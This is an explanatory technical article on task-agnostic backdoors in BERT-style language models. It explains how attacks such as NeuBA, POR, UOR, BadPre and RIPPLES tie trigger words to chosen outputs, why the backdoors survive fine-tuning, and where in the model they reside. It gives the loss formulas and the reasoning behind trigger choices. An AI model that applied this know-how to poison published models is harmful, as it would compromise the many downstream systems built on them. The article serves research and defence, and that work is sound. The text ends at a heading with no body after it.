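# Task-agnostic backdoors in pre-trained language models: learned output representations and searched triggers

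## Pre-trained language models and the backdoors they can carry

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that one organisation trains on a large amount of unlabelled text and that others then adapt to their own tasks, such as sorting reviews or catching spam. Few users can afford this initial training, so most download a pre-trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into such a model. The model works normally until a particular word or pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives an output that suits the attacker. A backdoor is task-agnostic if the attacker plants it without knowing what task (the "downstream task") the model will be used for. A task-agnostic backdoor is harder to build than one for a known task, but a single model with such a backdoor can compromise many different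 systems.

Most research on these attacks concerns BERT and similar models from 2018 to 2020, which turn text into vectors for a classifier to use. These models are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. But according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025), classifiers and other predictive systems still dominated most industrial uses of AI.

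### One sentence through a classifier

A classifier might have to label the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive or negative. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the design that this example follows.

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It also puts a token called CLS, for "classification", in front of every text. The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds two more vectors to it, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to. The sum is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT.

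The embeddings pass through the encoder, a stack of 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens on both sides, so the vector for "drags" comes to reflect the "but" that follows it. The last layer produces the output representations, one vector per token. BERT uses the one at the CLS position, written $C$, to represent the whole text rather than any particular word.

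The classification head does the rest. It is a small table of weights $W$ with one row per label. Multiplying $C$ by each row gives a score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

Suppose the review produces $C = (1, -1, 2)$, with three numbers instead of 768, and the head's rows are $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ for "negative" and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ for "positive". The scores are −1 and 1.5, so the head classifies the review as positive with a probability of about 92%. The head has no access to the review's words, only to $C$, and backdoors in pre-trained models exploit this. If something in the encoder replaced $C$ with $(-2, 2, -1)$, the scores would become 2 and −1.5, and the same head would classify the review as negative with a probability of about 97%, however positive its wording.

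BERT gets its weights from a fill-in-the-blank exercise. During pre-training the developers pick 15% of the tokens at random, hide most of them, and train the model to predict the originals from the context. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, with no human labels. (They also trained $C$ to tell whether one sentence follows another, and they warn that it is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until somebody fine-tunes the model.)

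Fine-tuning means attaching a new head to the model and training all the parameters on labelled examples of the task. For a task with two labels, the head adds 1,536 parameters to BERT's 110 million, and training takes a few hours at most on one graphics processor. Prompt-tuning trains far fewer parameters. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the whole model and trained only a few extra vectors placed in front of the embedded text. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five such vectors has 20,480 parameters. Their version needs no head because the model outputs the label as text. Adapting a model this way leaves all the published weights unchanged, including any that were poisoned.

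### Backdoors and adversarial examples

The idea of a backdoored network comes from computer vision. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a particular sticker, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger reduced the new model's accuracy by 25% on average, even though the Swedish data was not poisoned.

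For text, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\sum_{(x^{*},\,y_t)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{*};\theta),y_t\big)\Big]$$

$f$ is the model, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the output moves away from the label. The first sum covers clean texts with their true labels $y$ and keeps the model useful. The second covers texts $x^{*}$ that contain the trigger, all with the attacker's target label $y_t$. A user who tests the model on held-out data sees nothing wrong, because the first sum preserves performance on clean texts and the test data do not contain the trigger.

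An adversarial example also makes a classifier fail on an altered input, but it requires no tampering with training. The attacker searches for a small change to the input that causes a finished model to make an error. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. NIST classifies them as deployment-time attacks, and notes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time.

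A backdoor's trigger word most closely resembles a universal adversarial trigger, a phrase that fools an unmodified model on many different texts. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker changes. An adversarial attacker searches for a trigger that works on fixed weights, whereas a backdoor attacker changes the weights so that the model responds to a trigger chosen in advance. The distinction is less clear for UOR, a 2023 attack that can search for its trigger words and then train the weights to respond to them, but UOR is still a backdoor attack because it changes the weights.

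### Who controls what

In the usual threat model, the attacker is the publisher of the model. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this attacker full control over pre-training, including the corpus, the architecture and the weights. After a user downloads the model, the attacker has no control over it, never sees the user's data or fine-tuning settings, and has no access to the system in which the model is used. The backdoor must therefore survive the user's fine-tuning, and the model must perform well enough on clean text that people keep using it.

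The attacker still needs a way to submit text to the finished system. This is no obstacle with a spam filter or content filter, since anyone can send a message.

The user supplies the labelled data, the head and the training run, none of which is aimed at the backdoor. Attackers usually pick rare words as triggers. Kurita and colleagues point out that fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that rarely occurs in the user's data. A common word would also set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

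A defender, who may be the user or an auditor, can inspect the model in detail. Zhao and colleagues assume full access to the weights and a small set of clean texts. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) also assumes access to the model's gradients and attention weights, which show how strongly each token influences the others. The defender does not know the trigger, the target, or whether a backdoor exists at all, and has no samples of poisoned text. Cheng and colleagues divide the possible defences into those that inspect incoming texts and those that inspect the model. Ordinary software security practices help only a little. A checksum, for example, proves that a file is the one its publisher released, so it can expose a tampered copy but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.

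Research on current systems often assumes an attacker weaker than a publisher who controls the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, lists pre-training, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even the examples in a prompt as points where a backdoor can enter a large language model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker has far less control than such a publisher, and only adds a small number of documents to the pre-training corpus without touching the weights. The backdoor makes an AI agent take a harmful action rather than output a wrong label, and the attack succeeded more often on larger models.

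### Backdoors made for one task

The first attacks on pre-trained language models assumed that the attacker knew the task, or could guess it closely. The simplest carried the BadNets recipe over to text: train the model on labelled data in which some texts contain the trigger and carry the target label, then publish the weights. Kurita and colleagues saw the weakness in this. The user trains last, and the user's training can undo the attacker's. To first order, one step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ by

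$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P^{T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the loss that the user minimises. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this quantity is positive and every step weakens the backdoor. Their attack, RIPPLES, adds a penalty for such conflict, so that the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_P + \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla\mathcal{L}_P^{T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}\big)$$

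with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty. It also starts the trigger words off with embeddings borrowed from words that already go with the target label, such as words of praise. Both devices need the user's task data or a good stand-in for them.

The attack could work very well with a good stand-in dataset. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT using one set of reviews as the stand-in, then fine-tuned it on SST-2, which contains short film-review sentences. When the stand-in was longer film reviews from IMDb, the plain BadNets method flipped 14.5% of the negative sentences to positive, and RIPPLES flipped all of them. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, the plain method also flipped all of them. But with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, RIPPLES flipped only 50% to 56% across the three stand-ins.

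Li, Song and colleagues (2021) tried a different remedy in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. Fine-tuning mostly changes a network's upper layers, and a poisoning loss computed at the top mostly changes those layers too. Their attack, LWP, computes the loss at every layer, so that the early layers, which fine-tuning barely changes, also respond to the trigger.

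All of this concerns one kind of task. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well backdoors transfer to other kinds. They planted each backdoor using SST-2, fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on six tasks, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered texts that received the target label.

| Task after fine-tuning | BadNets | RIPPLES | LWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, the source) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
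| IMDB (sentiment) | 27.2% | 40.1% | 98.3% |
| Enron (spam) | 32.9% | 27.7% | 98.3% |
| Lingspam (spam) | 41.2% | 42.3% | 100.0% |
| Twitter (toxic language) | 14.0% | 17.3% | 95.2% |
| HateSpeech (toxic language) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Average | 52.6% | 54.6% | 95.2% |

The averages overstate how well BadNets and RIPPLES transfer, because they include SST-2 itself, where no transfer takes place, and HateSpeech, where a model with no backdoor already scores about 76% by a similar measure. Without those two rows, the averages are roughly 29% for BadNets, 32% for RIPPLES and 98% for LWP. BadNets did badly even on IMDB, which is a sentiment classification task like SST-2 but with longer texts.

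Such backdoors transfer poorly for two plausible reasons. First, the attacker trains the trigger to move $C$ towards one label under the SST-2 head, which the user discards. A spam head weights the same 768 numbers differently, so the change may have little effect on its output. Second, fine-tuning may overwrite the poison in the upper layers. LWP's success suggests that the second reason matters more, since LWP also trained on SST-2 labels alone and its backdoor still transferred to spam detection.

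LWP is an uncertain exception. In Li and colleagues' own tests, a backdoor planted through SST-2 flipped the predictions for only 15% of IMDB reviews, against 8.6% for a clean model. They fine-tuned at a learning rate five times higher than Du and colleagues did, and they put a single trigger into reviews that average 230 words. With ten triggers per review, the figure rose to 55.7%. A task-specific backdoor can therefore carry over to another dataset, but whether it does depends heavily on what the user does.

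### When the attacker does not know the task

The formula for the attacker's aim does not apply when the task is unknown, because there is no $y_t$ to put into it. A model on a public hub may later be used to sort news into four topics or encyclopaedia entries into fourteen. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), which studies models of sound, concludes that an attacker who does not know the task cannot fix a target label in advance, and that the realistic aim is to make the model fail.

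*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) took that route for text by corrupting the fill-in-the-blank exercise. Wherever a text contained a trigger, it replaced the correct answer for the hidden word with a random one. The model learned to produce useless representations for triggered text, which left any head on top of it without useful input. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the poisoned model scored 92.4% on clean sentences, slightly better than a clean model, and 51.3% on sentences with a trigger. The damage across the ten tasks ranged from a drop of about a fifth in question answering to a complete collapse in judging whether sentences are grammatical. Replacing the correct answer with its antonym had no effect, probably because a word and its opposite fit the same contexts.

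An accuracy of 51% on a two-way choice is close to chance. An attack with this effect sabotages the filter but is of limited use to a spammer, who wants it to label their messages "not spam" every time. Du and colleagues therefore distinguish BadPre from attacks that target specific labels.

An attacker can still make the model output a chosen label without knowing the task's labels in advance. Two attacks from 2021, NeuBA and POR, tie each of several triggers to its own fixed output vector, while UOR learns the vectors. Any head the user trains must assign each vector to some label, and the attacker finds out which by trying the triggers on the finished system.

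## How a trigger is tied to an output representation and reaches a new task

In NeuBA and POR, the attacker picks a trigger and a vector of 768 numbers, then trains the encoder to output that vector whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the text contains. The training target is a vector rather than a label, and a pre-trained model already produces output representations, so unlabelled text is enough for this training.

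### The two training objectives

NeuBA, short for "neuron-level backdoor attack", comes from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). It keeps the model's original pre-training exercise and adds a second one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BD}+\mathcal{L}_{PT},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{BD}=\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(P_t(x);\theta),\,v_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $\theta$ its parameters and $x$ an ordinary text. $P_t(x)$ is the same text with trigger $t$ inserted, and $v_t$ is the fixed vector the attacker assigned to $t$. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the entries of two vectors. For example, if a toy model's outputs had three entries, with $v_t = (1, 1, 1)$ and an encoder output of $(0.8, 1.1, 0.7)$, the error would be $(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3$, or about 0.047. Training pushes this error towards zero. The backdoor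 loss $\mathcal{L}_{BD}$ adds up these errors over all texts and triggers. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_{PT}$, is the ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss on clean text, which keeps the model useful.

POR stands for "predefined output representation". Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, dispense with the pre-training exercise. They make two copies of a clean model, freeze one as a reference and train the other. Let $T_i$ be the trained copy's output at token $i$, and $T'_i$ the reference's output at the same token. On a clean text, the loss is

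$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\sum_{i}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,\,T'_i)$$

and on a text with a trigger it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}=\sum_{i\notin\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,\,T'_i)+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,\,V)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens whose outputs the attacker wants to control. For text classification it contains only CLS, whose output is $C$. $V$ is the fixed vector for the trigger in question. The first sum in the second formula keeps all the other tokens where they were, and the last sum pulls the target tokens to $V$. If training succeeds completely, then

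$$F_{\mathcal{T}}\big(I(x,\alpha,r)\big)=V$$

for any text $x$, where $F_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the trained model's output at the target tokens and $I$ inserts the trigger $\alpha$ into the text $r$ times at random places.

The clean loss is essential because without it an encoder could bring the last sum to zero by outputting $V$ for every text, with or without a trigger. Shen and colleagues warn that the outputs for clean texts do drift to $V$ if nothing constrains them.

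Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) note in *LMSanitator* that NeuBA and POR both use mean squared error for the backdoor but preserve normal behaviour differently. NeuBA uses the fill-in-the-blank loss, which depends on the outputs at the hidden words and so constrains $C$ only indirectly. POR keeps every clean output, including the $C$ that most classifiers use, close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. Du and colleagues also prefer a frozen copy for UOR, because pre-training tasks differ from model to model and a copy is always available. After training, the attacker discards the copy, and the published model has the same architecture as a clean one.

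Zhao and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how such training affects a BERT model's outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

| Pair of texts | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Triggered and triggered | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Clean and triggered | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the clean model, adding the trigger word hardly changes a text's representation. In the backdoored model, adding it rotates the representation by almost 90 degrees, and the representations of otherwise unrelated texts that contain the trigger become nearly parallel. The similarity between clean texts stays about the same.

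Wei and colleagues saw the same collapse in a BERT that they had poisoned with POR. The representations of 200 SST-2 sentences were scattered when plotted in two dimensions, but all 200 gathered at one point when the trigger was inserted. They also inserted 200 ordinary words, one at a time, into a single sentence. The outputs stayed close together, far from the output that the trigger produced. In a poisoned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, however, the outputs matched the attacker's vector $V$ in their signs but differed from it in size.

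### From one vector to one label

If two triggered texts produce the same vector, any head, even one with several layers, must give them the same label, because it performs the same calculation on the same numbers. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence praising a book. Its representation begins $(-0.89, -0.37, \dots)$, and the head labels it positive. When the sentence instead names a book whose title is a trigger, every entry shown becomes 1.00 and the label changes to negative.

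Real triggered outputs only come close to $V$, so it matters how much error the head tolerates. Suppose that a simple linear head gives label $a$ the highest score at $V$. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of weights for $a$ and some other label $b$, and let $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ be the constants that the head adds to their scores. The lead of $a$ over $b$ is

$$m=(w_a-w_b)\cdot V+(\beta_a-\beta_b)$$

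and an output $V+\varepsilon$ is certain to keep the label $a$ if, for every other label $b$,

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert<\frac{m}{\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $V$ to the boundary between the two labels. The toy head for film reviews had the rows $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ for "negative" and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ for "positive", with no added constants. At $V = (1, 1, 1)$ its scores are 0 and 1, so it predicts "positive". The lead is 1 and the difference between the rows has length 1.22, so every output within 0.82 of $V$ gets the same label. This includes the imperfect output $(0.8, 1.1, 0.7)$, which is 0.37 away. The head would label both a furious review and a glowing one "positive" if they contained this trigger.

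This argument relies on a fixed encoder, but ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it may no longer map a triggered text to $V$. The backdoor still works as long as texts with the same trigger have representations that are close together and on the same side of the boundary. Du and colleagues plotted the representations of triggered texts for a BERT with three UOR triggers. Before fine-tuning, the texts formed a separate cluster for each trigger. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the clusters remained and together covered both the positive and the negative region. How long the link between trigger and representation lasts depends on the user's data and training.

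### Why nobody knows the label in advance

The attacker chooses $V$, but the label that $V$ produces depends on the user's training. Shen and colleagues explain that a different dataset, random starting point or fine-tuning run produces a different head, so the attacker cannot tell beforehand which label a trigger will cause. Zhang and colleagues found that this label changed with the random seed even when they fine-tuned a NeuBA model on the same task.

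The similarities in the table above suggest why. The user's labelled examples are clean, so the head learns from them how to divide the region where clean representations lie. $V$ lies in a quite different direction, so training on them has little effect on how the head labels it, and the head's random starting weights can decide the label.

Two toy heads show how this can happen. The first is the one above. The second comes from another run and has the rows $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$ for "negative" and $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$ for "positive". The clean review has $C = (1, -1, 2)$:

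| Head | Clean review | Triggered text, $V = (1, 1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| First run | positive, 92% | positive, 73% |
| Second run | positive, 95% | negative, 73% |

A user who compared the two heads on this review would see almost no difference between them, yet the same trigger has opposite effects.

An attacker, or a researcher measuring the attack, must find by experiment which label a trigger produces. Zhang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model an input containing only the trigger and took its prediction as the trigger's label. Du and colleagues found that this can mislead, because the representation of the trigger alone sometimes falls in a different region from that of a full text containing it. They inserted the trigger into the texts of a validation set and took the most frequent prediction. An outsider has no such set and must query the finished system.

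A trigger's label is settled only during fine-tuning, which also limits what one trigger can do. If the attacker only wants errors, any trigger works on texts whose true label differs from the trigger's. But an attacker who wants a particular label needs at least one trigger that happens to produce it, so NeuBA and POR plant several. POR-1 and POR-2 are two ways of spreading out the output vectors assigned to these triggers.

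### What the head reads

The attacker still has to guess which outputs the head will use. The set $\mathcal{T}$ in POR's objective encodes that guess.

CLS is the obvious target for most BERT classifiers. Some models have no such token, and their users average the outputs of all the tokens instead. A backdoor aimed at CLS alone would have little effect on that average, because POR's loss is designed to keep the other tokens' outputs from changing. In a text of 20 tokens, the average would move by only a twentieth of the change in $C$.

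Shen and colleagues therefore trained a BERT in which two triggers controlled the average itself, and fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews. They measured effectiveness by $E$, the smallest number of insertions that flips a text's label. The mean $E$ was 1.29 for one trigger and 1.00 for the other, so a single insertion was usually enough in reviews of about 99 words. Since an attacker may not know which kind of head the user will choose, Shen and colleagues also trained a model with one trigger aimed at the average and one at CLS. The values were 1.41 and 1.68, so covering both possibilities made the triggers slightly less effective, at least in this one comparison with two triggers.

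Named entity recognition requires a label for every token, such as "person", "place" or "not a name". The head classifies each token's output separately, so Shen and colleagues changed the outputs of all the tokens in a triggered text. They fine-tuned the model on CoNLL 2003, a standard dataset for this task. One trigger reduced accuracy over all tokens from 99.71% to 73.13%. Accuracy on the tokens in names fell from 98.47% to 0%, and a second trigger reduced it to 0.05%. The model labeled most of the names "not a name", so the attacker's vectors evidently fell in the head's region for that label. Most words in a text are not names, which would explain why overall accuracy stayed as high as 73%.

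UOR, by Du and colleagues, has a narrower target. It changes only the trigger word's output, so that the system labels the trigger as a name, while the other words in the sentence are meant to keep their labels. UOR is hard to compare with the other attack, which makes the system miss real names.

### Where the link sits in the model

POR trains the whole model, so the link between trigger and vector could be in the embeddings or the encoder. The embeddings are an obvious candidate because RIPPLES relies partly on them. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between a clean BERT and a backdoored one to make two hybrids, one with clean embeddings and the backdoored encoder and one with the reverse. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through all four models and compared the outputs by cosine similarity.

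| Hybrid model | Compared with | Clean texts | Triggered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, backdoored encoder | Backdoored model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean embeddings, backdoored encoder | Clean model | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean encoder | Backdoored model | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean encoder | Clean model | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On triggered texts, each hybrid behaves like the model that supplied its encoder. The backdoored encoder produces the attacker's vector even when it receives clean embeddings, and the backdoored embeddings have almost no effect on a clean encoder. Replacing the embedding layer with a trusted copy would therefore not remove the backdoor.

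This is good evidence because the experimenters changed one part of the model and observed the result. However, the experiment covers only one BERT model with one set of triggers, and it treats the encoder as a single block, so it doesn't show which of the 12 layers contain the link. A backdoor also doesn't have to be in the encoder. Du and colleagues describe an attack called EP, made for a known task, that changes only the trigger word's embedding.

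Shen and colleagues looked for a more precise answer in the attention weights. In each layer, an attention head (unrelated to the classification head) computes an update for every token as a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text:

$$o_i=\sum_{j}A_{i,j}\,u_j,\qquad \sum_{j}A_{i,j}=1$$

$u_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, $A_{i,j}$ is its weight in the update for token $i$, and $o_i$ is that update. If a trigger token has a weight of 0.9 in the update for CLS, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. This kind of weighting could explain how one short word overrides a whole review.

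In one experiment, inserting a short trigger into the sentence "I love the movie" changed the prediction from positive to negative. Attention maps for each layer, with all heads combined, showed that CLS in the clean model gave most weight to itself in layers 1 to 4 and had no strong preference after that. In the backdoored model, CLS gave high weight to one of the trigger's tokens in layers 7 to 12.

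The tokenizer had split this trigger into two tokens, and CLS gave very little weight to the second. Yet the first token alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many times the researchers inserted it. In the first three layers of the backdoored model, the first token gave weight to the second. Shen and colleagues conclude that the pieces of a trigger first combine and that CLS then takes the result from one of them. They call the token that CLS weights heavily the "star", the tokens that strengthen it "planets", and the tokens in some triggers that contribute nothing "comets". Six more triggers gave broadly similar maps, although the layers varied. One had its high weights in layers 8 to 10, and another had two stars.

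These maps are not enough evidence for the paper's conclusion that manipulating attention is the leading factor in the attack's success. All seven triggers came from one model, and every map used the same short sentence, so the maps don't show that CLS behaves this way in a long review. They also show where the weights are high, but not that the high weights cause the output. To test that, the researchers would have had to alter the weights and see whether the vector still appeared.

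Later work confirms that the pattern occurs in other backdoored models and that combined maps are a crude way to study it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined BERT models poisoned by a different attack. Attention concentrated on the trigger only when the input contained one, as Shen and colleagues would expect. But the concentration varied greatly between heads, and the contrast with other tokens was clearest in the top 1% of heads, which would be one or two of the 144 in the BERT used for POR. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) likewise found that triggers produce highly consistent attention patterns in certain heads, across several models and settings.

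A method called activation patching can test causes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied it to text-generating models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, in which a three-word Latin trigger switches the output from English to French or German. They ran each model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one component with its output for the real trigger, and measured

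$$\Delta_l=\log p\big(y\mid\tilde{x},\,a_l(\tilde{x})\leftarrow a_l(x)\big)-\log p(y\mid\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the text with the real trigger, $\tilde{x}$ the text with the fake one, $a_l$ the output of component $l$, and $y$ the first token of the continuation in the new language. A large $\Delta_l$ means that the component carries information about the trigger. This information formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In a 12-layer BERT that would be roughly the first three layers, which is where Shen and colleagues saw the trigger's pieces combine. The agreement is only suggestive, because the models and the backdoor are of a different kind.

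Lasnier and colleagues also object to studies that compare a clean model with a poisoned one, because poisoning changes more than the model's response to the trigger. They avoid this problem by comparing real and fake triggers within a single model. The objection applies to the POR attention maps, but less to the embedding swap, because the hybrids stayed close to both original models on clean texts and differed sharply only on triggered ones.

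Attempts to destroy the link have not settled which layers hold it either. Zhang and colleagues reset the top layers of poisoned models to random values and inferred that BERT's NeuBA backdoor is mainly in those layers. Du and colleagues reset BERT's last layer, the small "pooler" layer that follows it, or both, and UOR's triggers still worked. Du and colleagues suggest that earlier layers create the link and that changes to later layers only alter which label each trigger reaches. The two attacks may store their links at different depths.

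## What fine-tuning erases and what it leaves

Neural networks tend to lose earlier learning when they train on something new, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor in a pre-trained model partly survives fine-tuning because the user's data almost never contains the trigger. How much survives depends heavily on the amount of data and on whether the user trains the pre-trained weights.

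### Why clean data has little effect on a backdoor

Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the loss on the training texts. Suppose that one unit inside the encoder detects the trigger. Its activation is $h=\max(0,\,s-1)$, where $s$ measures how strongly the trigger is present, and it adds $h\,u$ to the output representation $C$, for some vector $u$. A triggered text with $s = 2$ gives $h = 1$ and shifts the output by the whole of $u$. A clean text with $s = 0.1$ gives $h = 0$. The gradient of the user's loss with respect to $u$ is

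$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{FT}}{\partial u}=h\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{FT}}{\partial C}$$

which is zero for every clean text, however wrong the prediction. The weights that compute $s$ get no gradient through this unit either, since a small change in $s$ leaves $h$ at zero. In this toy model no amount of clean data would remove the backdoor.

In a real encoder, many of the weights that carry the trigger's signal also process ordinary text, so fine-tuning does change them. In the text-generating models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, the attention heads that process the language-switching trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The top ten heads of each kind had three to six in common, a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets) of 0.18 to 0.43. Some overlap is unsurprising for a trigger that switches the language,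 and a trigger tied to an arbitrary vector may rely less on existing parts of the model.

Zhao and colleagues designed Patronus around the way fine-tuning changes the attacker's vectors. A vector that a defender finds in the published model may no longer match the one in the fine-tuned model, but the trigger words stay the same.

Kurita and colleagues give a first-order formula for the change in the poisoning loss, $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P^{T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, which applies to both the toy unit and the shared weights. For $u$, the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is zero, so the product is zero. For shared weights, the product can be positive or negative, and the change scales with the learning rate $\eta$. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang and colleagues found that NeuBA's success rate in BERT fell significantly as the learning rate rose, on all three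 of their text tasks. High learning rates can also reduce accuracy on clean text, which limits their use as a remedy.

The formula describes one small step and can be misleading about a whole training run. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families of chatbot-style models. For an ordinary BadNets trigger, they found a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the gradients of the poisoned and clean tasks. According to the formula, a positive value should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor, yet fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data cut the success rate from 100% to 70%. One possible reason is that they took the gradients with respect to the last layer's token vectors, while the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. A trigger they had optimised for persistence had a similarity of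 0.60 and kept its 100% success rate, but two triggers are too few to establish how similarity relates to forgetting. The existing attacks they tested lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, so newer and larger models also forget backdoors.

### The effectiveness value

To measure forgetting, Shen and colleagues replaced the attack success rate with a count of insertions. Their objection to the success rate was that it depends on an arbitrary choice. A single trigger may never flip a long review, which gives a rate of 0%, while a large number of triggers may flip every short one. The effectiveness value $E$ of a trigger $\alpha$ on a text $x$ is the smallest number of insertions that gives the text the trigger's label:

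$$E(\alpha,x)=\min\{\,r:\ \hat{y}(I(x,\alpha,r))=\hat{y}(\alpha)\,\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the label the fine-tuned model predicts, $I$ inserts $r$ copies of the trigger as before, and $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ is the label predicted for the trigger alone. The definition applies only to texts that do not already have that label.

Suppose a trigger's label is "positive", and four negative reviews turn positive after 1, 1, 2 and 4 insertions. The mean of $E$ is 2, and the success rate is 50% with one insertion per review and 75% with three. A success rate measured at three insertions is the same whether a trigger needs one insertion or three, so it can miss the early stages of forgetting. However, a few texts that need many insertions can raise the mean of $E$ a great deal.

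Shen and colleagues tried five types of trigger in BERT, from obscure words to book titles, and fine-tuned each model on 8,000 Amazon reviews. The average $E$ for each type was between 1.9 and 3.1.

### More data and more passes

In their main test of forgetting, Shen and colleagues planted nine triggers in one BERT model and fine-tuned it on random samples of Amazon reviews, doubling the sample size from 1,000 up to 512,000. For most triggers, $E$ hardly changed with small samples and began to rise at about 128,000 reviews, when the model had largely forgotten two of the nine. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked.

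Wei and colleagues cite the same experiment and put the start of the decline at 32,000 reviews. The threshold is imprecise because results for individual triggers were erratic. One trigger's $E$ was almost twice another's after 8,000 reviews but far below the other's after 16,000. Shen and colleagues suggest that the different samples pushed the weights in different directions.

They also looked at 221 classification datasets on Hugging Face and found that 167 of them, about three-quarters, had fewer than 100,000 examples. They conclude that most real datasets are too small to remove the backdoor. This seems right, but the count doesn't account for how many people use each dataset, and the largest are often the most popular.

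Repeating the same data had much less effect. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 25 epochs, or passes over the training set, and measured $E$ after each. For most triggers, $E$ rose gradually and then levelled off, though for some it spiked briefly at the twelfth epoch. Accuracy on clean reviews exceeded 94% after the first epoch and stayed between 94% and 95%, with no visible relation to $E$. At their usual 8,000 reviews, 25 epochs amount to 200,000 training examples, more than a single pass over 128,000 reviews. The comparison is rough because the runs on larger samples may have made several passes, but it suggests that variety in the data matters more than the amount of training.

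The mathematics of the loss supports this. For a softmax classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score of the correct label is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{FT}}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1$$

where $z_y$ is that score and $p_y$ the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The toy head for film reviews gave its review a probability of 92%, so this gradient has size 0.08. Once repeated training has raised the probability to 99.9%, the size is 0.001 and the review barely changes the weights any more. New reviews include some that the model still gets wrong, and these continue to move the weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary text.

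### A conflicting result on Yelp

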